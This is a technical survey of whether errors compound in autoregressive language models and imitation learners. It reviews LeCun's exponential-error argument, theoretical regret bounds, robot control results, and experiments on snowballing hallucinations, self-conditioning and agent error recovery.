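Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about language models in 2023. They are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token on the basis of the tokens before it. LeCun lets $e$ be the probability that a token takes the response outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

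$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

*Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on LeCun's keynote at an MIT event that year, gives this formula. He accepted that training could reduce $e$ but argued that it could never remove the problem, and concluded that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive. He was still telling audiences that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

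The formula is $p^H$ with $p = 1-e$, so it describes mistakes that ruin the task without necessarily causing more mistakes. It also isn't specific to SFT and would apply equally to a model trained with RL.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that $e$ is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, mentions that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

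Independence may be the least important of these assumptions. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ makes the answer irreparably wrong, given that none of the earlier tokens did. Then the probability of a correct answer is

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

whether or not errors are independent. This product shrinks exponentially only if the risk per token stays reasonably high as the answer gets longer. In practice, the risk varies a lot from token to token. Once a model has written "1234 × 8 =", the next four digits matter much more than the layout of the rest of the line. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% risk, and all its other tokens are harmless, it will be right about 90% of the time whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000.

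The assumption that errors can't be repaired matters more. One contributor to an exchange in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then revise it, so the probability that its current answer is wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Errors therefore don't have to accumulate, but this doesn't show that models correct their mistakes often enough.

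Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula is a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning to the track after a slip. In the example with a 10% chance of repair, the model has about a 99% chance of being on track after 1,000 steps, and this hardly changes if the task gets longer. LeCun's formula gives only 37% for the same slip rate. Both figures can be correct, because 37% is the chance of writing all 1,000 steps without a slip and 99% is the chance of being right at the end. A formal proof that a program will check line by line needs every step to be right, while a user who only wants the answer to a sum needs only the final result to be right.

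LeCun's formula could still hold if $e$ counted only errors from which the model will not recover. But $e$ would then differ from the ordinary rate of wrong tokens, and it might be extremely small.

Ren and colleagues' GPQA results give a rough idea of how small the risk of an irreparable error per token would have to be. If every token in a response carried the same risk, their model's accuracy of 41.8% in about 1,000 tokens before SFT would mean a risk of about one in 1,100 per token. Its accuracy of 63.4% in about 9,000 tokens after SFT would mean a risk of about one in 20,000. Training may have made individual tokens somewhat more reliable, but the ability to check and revise an answer seems a more likely explanation for most of this difference. The calculation can't confirm that, because longer responses may contain more harmless tokens, and some correct answers on a multiple-choice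 test are lucky guesses.

Miranda proposes a more direct test but reports no results. It would measure success at different lengths to determine whether LeCun's formula or the two-state model fits better. The systems tested would include a checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the Lean language, so that they could go back and try again after an invalid step. If the two-state model fitted better, this would show that language models with checkers are not doomed in LeCun's sense. The checker would be finding the mistakes, so this result would not show that the language model had learnt to recover by itself.

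## Is the growth of errors unavoidable in theory?

Ross and Bagnell's bound of $eH^2$ takes the error rate $e$ as given, but more demonstrations can reduce $e$. Later theorists therefore asked how many demonstrations a model needs to perform nearly as well as the expert, and how that number grows with the length of the task, $H$. They measure performance by regret, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the model's. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed $H$.

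Depending on the assumptions, the answers range from no growth with length at all to exponential growth.

### Learning every step separately

Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite number of states, $|S|$, in which the expert may follow a different rule at each step. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each state at each step, and filling in one entry tells it nothing about the others. For any learning method, they show, there is a task on which the regret after $n$ demonstrations is at least of order

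$$\frac{|S|H^2}{n}.$$

With ten states and 100,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, this bound is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 100 for a task of 1,000. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate if the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and comes within a factor of $\log n$ if the expert's choices are partly random. In this setting, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the number of steps.

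The proof relies on states so rare that the demonstrations miss some of them. If each comes up with a probability of about $1/n$ at each step, the learner meets an unfamiliar state with a probability of about $|S|/n$ per step, or $|S|H/n$ over the whole task. It has to guess what to do in that state, and if it guesses wrong it can lose all the remaining reward, which adds the second factor of $H$.

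The limit also holds if the learner practises for $n$ episodes and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches. Many of the rare states still remain unseen after those $n$ episodes, and when the learner later reaches one and guesses wrong, even the expert could not recover from the mistake.

Knowing where each action leads does help. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that copies the expert in familiar states and, in unfamiliar ones, chooses actions that make the learner's overall pattern of visits resemble the expert's. The method's regret is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/n$ when the expert always acts the same way in a given state.

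This knowledge is available when a model writes plain text, because each token goes at the end of the prefix. But a table of prefixes would be useless, because almost every prefix encountered in use would be new. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prefixes of ten tokens. Language models work only because what they learn from one prefix carries over to others.

### One policy for the whole response

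Foster and colleagues replace the table with a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, called a policy class. For a transformer, it contains one policy for every possible setting of the parameters, and the same parameters choose every token. They assume that the class contains the expert's own policy. If the expert and all the candidates are deterministic, meaning that they always act the same way after a given prefix, the main argument is short:

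1. For each candidate, let $q$ be the share of the expert's complete responses in which the candidate would choose a different token at least once.
2. The chance that this candidate agrees with all $n$ demonstrations is $(1-q)^n$, which is at most $e^{-qn}$.
3. Adding up these chances over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all the demonstrations has $q \le \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.
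4. When such a candidate writes its own response, it also departs from the expert's response with probability $q$, because the two prefixes are identical until the first difference.
5. A departure costs at most $H$, so the regret is at most

$$H\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Ross and Bagnell's argument starts from the average error per step and gains an extra factor of $H$ because the first mistake could occur at any of the $H$ steps. Counting the responses that contain a mistake avoids this factor. It returns if each step has its own policy, because the number of possible combinations of policies then grows exponentially with $H$. The table gives the bound for 100,000 demonstrations, a $\delta$ of 5%, and a million candidate policies, either for the whole task or for each step.

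| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| A separate policy for each step | 1.4 | 138 |

A shared policy does better because a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the same rule. A long multiplication has more carries than a short one, so a candidate policy that carries wrongly is more likely to differ from it somewhere. If only the final answer is rewarded, a departure from the demonstration lowers the reward by at most 1, and the bound doesn't depend on the length.

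Real models give probabilities and never fit their training data perfectly, so the analysis for them uses the logarithmic loss. If the token losses for a demonstration add up to $L$, the model writes exactly that response with probability $e^{-L}$. With a deterministic expert, the model therefore departs from the expert's response with probability $1-e^{-L}$, which is at most $L$. The regret is at most $H$ times the average of $L$ on new prompts.

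Foster and colleagues prove a more general result using the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the expert's probabilities for complete responses,

$$D^2 = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P_{\text{model}}(y)} - \sqrt{P_{\text{expert}}(y)}\right)^2.$$

$D^2$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no response in common. Minimising the logarithmic loss over the demonstrations makes $D^2$ at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a deterministic expert, the regret is at most $4HD^2$. If training stops with the total loss per demonstration slightly above its minimum, this regret bound rises by an amount on the order of $H$ times the excess.

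A low loss per token is still not enough to avoid a quadratic bound on regret. If the loss stays at 0.001 per token, the total loss is $0.001H$ and the bound becomes $0.001H^2$. The result for shared policies is encouraging because, with enough demonstrations, the total loss becomes small, not just the average.

### The value of asking the expert

How much a learner gains from asking the expert depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Let $Q_h(x,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the learner takes action $a$ in state $x$ and the expert does everything after that. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ is the largest loss from one wrong action:

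$$\mu = \max_{x,\,a,\,h}\ \big[\,Q_h(x, a_{\text{expert}}) - Q_h(x,a)\,\big]_+ .$$

The parameter $\mu$ corresponds to $u$ in Ross and colleagues' bound, but measures lost reward instead of added cost. It is about 1 if the expert can correct any mistake in one step, and can be as large as $H$ if a mistake is irreversible. For DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the model reaches, Foster and colleagues give a regret of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$. In the table, $\Pi_h$ is the set of candidate policies for step $h$ when each step has its own policy.

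| | Recorded demonstrations only | Asking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $\mu H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
| A separate policy for each step | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ | $\mu H\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |

With separate policies, asking the expert reduces the bound's growth from $H^2$ to $H$ as long as $\mu$ is near 1. This gain disappears if mistakes can't be repaired, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case. With a shared policy, recorded demonstrations already give linear growth, so asking the expert improves the bound only if $\mu$ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also construct a task with only two candidate policies and $\mu = 1$ on which every method, interactive or not, has regret of at least order $H/n$.

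These are worst-case results, and asking the expert can still help a great deal on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example, which they admit is somewhat contrived. The expert's first choice is so complicated that learning to imitate it takes an enormous number of demonstrations, but making up for a poor first choice is simple. A learner with only recordings has to learn the complicated choice, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the simple correction from a few episodes.

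### Testing the prediction

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on two standard control tasks: Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward was the same at every length. The imitators started from new random parameters but had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert's policy.

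Regret hardly changed with demonstration length in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more examples. In a Walker2d run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, the loss on held-out demonstrations was also a good predictor of the reward the imitator earned when it acted alone.

In the language experiment, Foster and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style transformer to complete bracket sequences such as ([()]){}, with a reward of 1 if every bracket closed in the right order. They then trained a second model to imitate the first. This time, with a fixed number of demonstrations, regret rose with the length of the sequence.

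Their explanation is that longer sequences need a more complex policy, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ larger. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert's parameters, did grow with length, which is plausible but indirect evidence. Walking and BeamRider are also unusually favourable tests. A walker repeats much the same stride over 50 steps or 500, whereas the later steps of a long proof may need ideas that the earlier ones didn't.

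### Experts who vary their choices

An expert who writes "Total" half the time and "Sum" the other half is not deterministic, so the regret bound above does not apply. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{H\log|\Pi|\log n}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. The choice between "Total" and "Sum" adds nothing to $\sigma^2$, because either word leads to the same result. A random choice between a sound method and a faulty one does add to it.

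If many choices strongly affect the expected reward, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $H^2$, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given regret grows with the square of the length. Asking the expert doesn't help in the worst case. If no single choice changes the expected reward by more than a fixed amount, the number grows only in proportion to $H$. If only the final answer counts, the main term again doesn't depend on the length. With a random expert, though, halving that term takes four times as many demonstrations, whereas halving the bound for a deterministic expert takes twice as many.

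### When the model cannot represent the expert

The assumption that the class contains the expert's policy often fails. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, known as misspecification, and gives the example of training a weak student model on a powerful teacher's text.

Misspecification matters because minimising the logarithmic loss can select the worse model. Suppose the class has only two models. The first copies the expert perfectly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of about 0.37, which is a loss of 1 per token. The second has a total loss of 5 on every response, whatever its length, so it reproduces the expert's text less than 1% of the time. If responses have 100 tokens, the first model's average loss is 1, and training selects it. If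 they have 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 10, and training selects the second model, even though the first still copies the expert perfectly on 99% of prompts.

Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert with the smallest that any model in the class could achieve. With the logarithmic loss, the ratio of the first to the second can grow in proportion to $H$, and it can be infinite if a model in the class gives zero probability to something the expert writes.

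The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth. A statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator keeps the ratio below a constant whatever the length. It compares every candidate with every rival, using a score that limits the influence of any one demonstration. But the method requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, which makes it impractical for large models.

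Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid error growth in proportion to $H$. It is unclear how much this result matters in practice, because the proof uses a separate policy for each step and the best candidate's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$, so the error would stay negligible even after multiplication by $H$. They acknowledge this weakness and leave finding a stronger example as an open problem.

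Their third result concerns computing time in simplified language models, where training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the ratio from growing roughly as some power of the length or the number of features. If there are only two possible tokens, however, an algorithm can reduce the growth to $H/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens at a time, but the data and computing time it needs rise steeply with $K$.

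A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities has another option. If the student gives the demonstrated token a probability $p_t$ and the teacher gives it $p_t^*$, the smoothed loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\big((1-\lambda)\,p_t+\lambda\,p_t^*\big),$$

with a small $\lambda$. Mixing in the teacher's probability stops one very unlikely token from producing an enormous penalty. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, this removes the danger of an infinite ratio but not the growth with $H$. However, their result on computing time doesn't cover learners that see the teacher's probabilities, so a better method might exist for them.

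### Robots and continuous actions

A language model can choose exactly the same token as the expert, but a robot's steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so nearly every step contains a small error. The effect depends on whether these errors grow or fade. An error of 0.001 that grows by 10% at each step reaches about 14 after 100 steps. If errors instead shrink by 10% at each step, the total never exceeds 0.01, even with a new error of 0.001 at every step.

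Errors can compound even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die out by themselves. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) assume that the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and that the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. They prove that on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic learned policy still makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

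The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that cannot be distinguished using the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilises at least one of the systems, because its reaction to each small deviation makes the next one larger.

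Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system and found that ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. Sending no commands, or random ones, produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy they tried. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors. But if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, simple behaviour cloning works.

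Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that roboticists already use. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions and carries them out without observing the state in between, so it stops reacting to its own errors at every step. If the system is stable by itself and the chunk is long enough, the errors fade before the policy next observes the state. Many robot arms are stable in this way because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast built-in controller moves the arm there.

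For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations. The recordings then show how the expert responds to small deviations, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did for ALVINN. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, without consulting the expert again. On a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

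In practice, chunking may help mainly by making up for a policy's lack of memory. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies that received only the last two camera images. When these policies imitated people, they did best with chunking, carrying out several actions before using new images. When they imitated programs whose actions depended only on information available to the policy, they did best using new images after every action. People also rely on memory, for example to decide when a pause has lasted long enough, and two images don't show how long a pause has lasted. Chunking commits the policy to a sequence of actions, so it doesn't have to choose again at each step.

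With only 100 demonstrations of a simulated furniture-assembly task, compounding errors did affect the best chunk length. Even policies that imitated a memoryless program did best when they carried out four actions at a time. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the effect was small. Giving the policy more images worked better than using long chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from a program that imitated human pauses and hesitations, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-image policy. Zeng and colleagues tested compounding errors on only this task, so the results may differ on others.

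### Which assumptions fit a language model?

When a language model is fine-tuned on text from another model, its actions are discrete tokens, so the exponential results for robots do not carry over. The model also uses the same parameters at every step, which rules out the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues found for a separate policy at each step. Foster and colleagues' results are therefore the closest match, but two of their assumptions are doubtful.

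Developers often sample the teacher's responses at random, so the teacher isn't deterministic. This randomness does little harm if it affects only the wording, but it may matter more if it often determines whether the answer is right. Keeping only correct responses removes some of that randomness, but it also creates a new expert that never fails, whose choices may be harder for the student to represent.

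The student may also be unable to represent the teacher exactly. If Qwen2.5-7B learns from a copy of itself that has been through RL, some setting of its parameters reproduces the teacher exactly, but such a setting might not exist if it learns from the larger Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues got better results from the RL-trained copy's responses than from Qwen3-14B's, which fits this theory, but differences in answer format could explain much of the gap.

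All the bounds also assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in training, so they cover own-error shift but not task shift.

With realistic numbers of demonstrations, the bounds are too loose to tell us much. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion. By this crude count, a developer would need roughly 89 billion demonstrations to bring $\log|\Pi|/n$ below 1, yet models learn useful behaviour from a few thousand. Pretraining surely explains most of this gap, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already makes most of the right choices and usually changes it only a little. The bounds count every possible setting equally, however far it is from the pretrained model.

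The bound for a deterministic expert is also pessimistic because it allows for losing all the reward as soon as the model writes a token the expert would not have written, even if that token is a harmless synonym or a mistake the model corrects in the next line.

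## Do language models make more mistakes after their own mistakes?

In theory, one mistake may lead to no further mistakes or to many, so we need experiments to answer the question. The earliest experiments used models trained only with teacher forcing.

### The debate over exposure bias

If self-written prefixes harm a model, its writing should improve when real text replaces them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it prefixes taken from real articles, prefixes it had written itself, real prefixes with the words shuffled, and strings of random words. The model continued its own text about as well as real text, and even after random words its output had the basic structure of English.

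They divided the quality of the writing after real prefixes by its quality after self-written ones. On BLEU, a score for overlap with real text, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. On a second measure, which compares next-word probabilities, the difference was only 1 or 2%. Shuffled prefixes did more harm. Their BLEU ratio rose from 1.06 at 20 words to 1.10 at 60, but this effect faded as the model wrote on.

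Arora and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-2. They had it continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. At each token, they compared its probabilities with those of a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the expert. The total error grew faster than the length of the text. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, its total error was 61% higher than it would have been at its error rate on real text. With ordinary random sampling, it was 39% higher.

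The growth they describe as near-quadratic is far below the worst case. Over 500 tokens, the bound of $eH^2$ allows 500 times the error of a model whose mistakes don't accumulate, while the highest total in their comparison of sampling methods was 1.7 times that error. The stand-in expert had learnt only from real text, so its probabilities may be unreliable after GPT-2's stranger passages.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the models picked their tokens. He and colleagues used random sampling. Always choosing the most likely token made GPT-2 write the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over. The measures also differ. Arora and colleagues used logarithms of probabilities, so a few tokens to which GPT-2 gave very low probabilities can dominate the total.

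Machine translations often become less accurate towards the end. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) found that earlier errors contribute to this drop, but less than the literature had claimed. They also found that translations into Japanese tend to be more accurate towards the end. They attribute most of the pattern to sentence structure, since English phrases mostly branch to the right and Japanese ones to the left.

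### Defending a wrong answer

Mistakes are hard to define in open-ended prose, so later experiments used questions with definite answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a new conversation GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

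Zhang and colleagues call the tendency of language models to make more mistakes after their own mistakes "hallucination snowballing". They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, connecting flights, and US senators who had represented a given state and attended a given university. GPT-4 began its response with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning, 96% of the time. It got 17% of the questions right, and ChatGPT got 40% right. When the researchers asked each model separately about its own false claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

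These percentages may overstate the models' ability to recognise false claims. Every claim in the follow-up questions was false, so a model inclined to say no would have rejected it even if it couldn't work out the answer. The same inclination might explain why GPT-4 so often said that prime numbers were not prime. It can't explain the errors about senators and flights, where the models wrongly answered yes.

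Snowballing is also slightly different from becoming more error-prone. Since 9677 is prime, any explanation for answering "no" must be false. The model can avoid a second error only by taking back the first, which GPT-4 did in a small number of cases.

The models made far fewer mistakes when asked to think step by step before answering. They got every question about senators right, and were wrong on at most 10% of the questions about primes and 30% of those about flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong responses contained a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Choosing tokens more randomly had little effect.

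### Separating past errors from the length of the text

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so easy that a model would rarely fail a single step. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user names one word, and the model must reply with the sum of the values of all the words named so far, without writing out any working.

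| Word | Value | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 |
| coach | −31 | 57 |
| doubt | −64 | −7 |

Only new mistakes count. If the model wrongly replies 47 to "coach", a reply of −17 to "doubt" is still correct, because 47 − 64 = −17. The prompt supplies all the facts and the whole plan, so failures can't come from missing knowledge or poor planning.

The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would also produce a mistake in about half of runs by then, so this doesn't show that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which is better evidence. The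 models were almost perfect when tested separately on looking up values and on adding two numbers, which suggests that the difficulty was in keeping track of the total.

Longer conversations ordinarily contain more mistakes, so either the length or the mistakes could cause the decline in accuracy. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier replies were correct, so length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier replies were wrong, even though the conversation was the same length. The researchers call this additional decline self-conditioning.

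Larger models were less affected by long histories. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning increased with model size.

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly a model reacts to a small share of errors. Suppose a model's error rate is $a$ after a correct history and rises in proportion to the share $f$ of earlier replies that are wrong, to $a + bf$. In a long run, the share of wrong replies settles where the two are equal:

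$$f = a + bf, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

If $a$ is 1% and $b$ is 0.5, self-conditioning raises the long-run error rate only from 1% to 2%. If $b$ is 0.9, the rate rises to 10%. The effect can therefore be clear in a history where most replies are wrong, but a fairly reliable model may never produce such a history on its own.

### Why thinking models escaped

The results changed when Sinha and colleagues switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each reply. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

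They suggest two possible reasons. Training with RL may lead thinking models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns may also help, because the model then thinks about each new turn afresh. When they read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier replies. The models may have added up the values again from the beginning, since all the words the user had named were still in the conversation. Recalculating in this way would not restore a file that an agent had deleted by mistake.

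Gemma3 models, which have no thinking mode, did worse after a history with errors even when they reasoned step by step. This test was less clean because the models stopped reasoning unless their earlier turns also contained reasoning, so the researchers had to generate flawed reasoning to go with the wrong replies.

Sinha and colleagues also told the models to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each reply. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks had used up the space available for the conversation. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

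Hiding all but the most recent turns worked much better. This removes old mistakes from the prefix but also shortens it, so either change could explain the improvement. Hiding turns also suits this task unusually well, because the latest total contains all the information the model needs from the earlier turns.

### A mistake that persists without multiplying

A model can continue from a wrong number in its prefix without making new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process and number 400 records one at a time. The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs. In a follow-up experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's numbers at around record 100 and let the model continue. In all 20 runs, it kept counting from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 records later.

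By Sinha and colleagues' standard, the model made no new mistake in those later lines. But adding 1 is far easier than keeping a running sum, and a single error after a hundred correct lines tests the model much less than a history full of errors would.

When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually on the next line. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each record made the model miscount, and Serval gave the correct number once, after the first error. Of the 14 runs that continued long enough to judge, the model returned to the correct count and stayed on it in four, returned temporarily in five and never returned in the other five.

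The same study found a decline that past mistakes can't explain. The model also had to flag records it had seen before. Even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the model got this wrong in about 0.1% of steps before record 200 and slightly over 1% afterwards. There were only five late errors on each of the two computers that ran the experiment. The task also gets harder over time, since only later records can repeat something from 150 or 300 records earlier.

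### How often do agents recover?

Agents can look at a web page or an error message after each action, which gives them more chances to notice a mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,259 recorded runs for errors and checked whether the agent repaired each one without help. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. The first three rows of the table cover browser and desktop tasks, and the last covers a different set of web tasks.

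| Model | Runs | Errors | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors per run than its predecessor and repaired a larger share of them. Its advantage in repairs was about as large when comparing only tasks where all three models in the first group made errors. GPT-5's low figure is hard to compare with the others because GPT-5 used different agent software on different tasks, and the records of its runs had no screenshots. All four models now have successors, which may recover more often.

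Across the browser and desktop tasks, agents repaired 54.8% of errors. Half of these repairs took no more than two steps, though one took 78. This pattern doesn't fit a model in which every error has the same chance of repair at each step. In that model, a median of two steps would imply a chance of about 30% per step, and only about one error in 1,000 would remain after 20 steps. But agents never repaired 45% of their errors. Some runs probably ended too soon for a repair, but it seems likely that agents repair many errors almost immediately and have little chance of repairing others.

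Agents that repaired all their errors completed the task in 60.0% of runs, compared with 20.6% for agents that repaired none. This correlation probably overstates the benefit of a repair, because easy tasks make both repair and success more likely. The two measures also overlap, since an unrepaired error can itself prevent the agent from completing the task. Agents that repaired only some of their errors completed 18.0% of their tasks, no better than those that repaired none. But these runs had at least two errors each, so the tasks may have been harder.

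Duan and colleagues also looked at errors that occurred after an agent had repaired an earlier one. Agents repaired 76.0% of these later errors when they were of the same type as the earlier one, and 47.5% when they were of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse a solution that has worked before. If so, a past mistake can sometimes make an agent more reliable, provided the agent repaired it. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to repair than others.

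A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did much worse in *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), which ran it on two tests of tool use and used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to label the errors. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 84% of its runs. It later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. On τ²-Bench, the harder of the two tests for this model, it repaired every error in only 3.4% of the runs that contained any.

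Neither study compares how often an agent errs before and after its first mistake. Such a comparison would be difficult because a hard task can cause both the first error and the second. Sinha and colleagues read explanations of failed agent runs in an existing dataset and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that whether a step in these tasks is correct is often a matter of judgement.

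### Unfamiliar text or a good prediction?

One explanation for self-conditioning is the usual account of own-error shift, that a model predicts less reliably after an unfamiliar prefix.

The other explanation is that the model is predicting too well. Mistakes in human writing tend to cluster, because some writers are careless and others don't understand their subject. A model that has learnt this pattern should expect a page with three wrong sums to contain a fourth. Let $z$ be the type of writer and $s$ the prefix. If errors depend only on the type of writer, the chance that the next sum is wrong is

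$$P(\text{error} \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\, P(\text{error} \mid z).$$

Suppose careful writers get one sum in 100 wrong and careless writers one in five. The table gives the predicted chance that the next sum is wrong too if all the sums so far have been wrong.

| Wrong sums so far | 10% of writers are careless | 0.1% of writers are careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 14.1% | 1.4% |
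| 2 | 19.6% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 17.9% |

SFT on correct solutions might have a similar effect to reducing the share of careless writers. In the example, a smaller share keeps the predicted error rate low after one mistake but makes little difference after three.

These predictions are right for text by an unknown writer, but they are misleading when a model reads its own output. The model wrote the wrong sum itself, so the error is not evidence that it is supposed to imitate a careless writer. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses the word "delusions" for the general problem, in which an agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". Delusions occur when a hidden factor, such as a writer's skill, obscures how actions in the training data relate to what follows them. The paper proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model learns about the task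 only from their effects. In the first column of the example, the predicted error rate would then stay at 2.9% however many mistakes the model had made.

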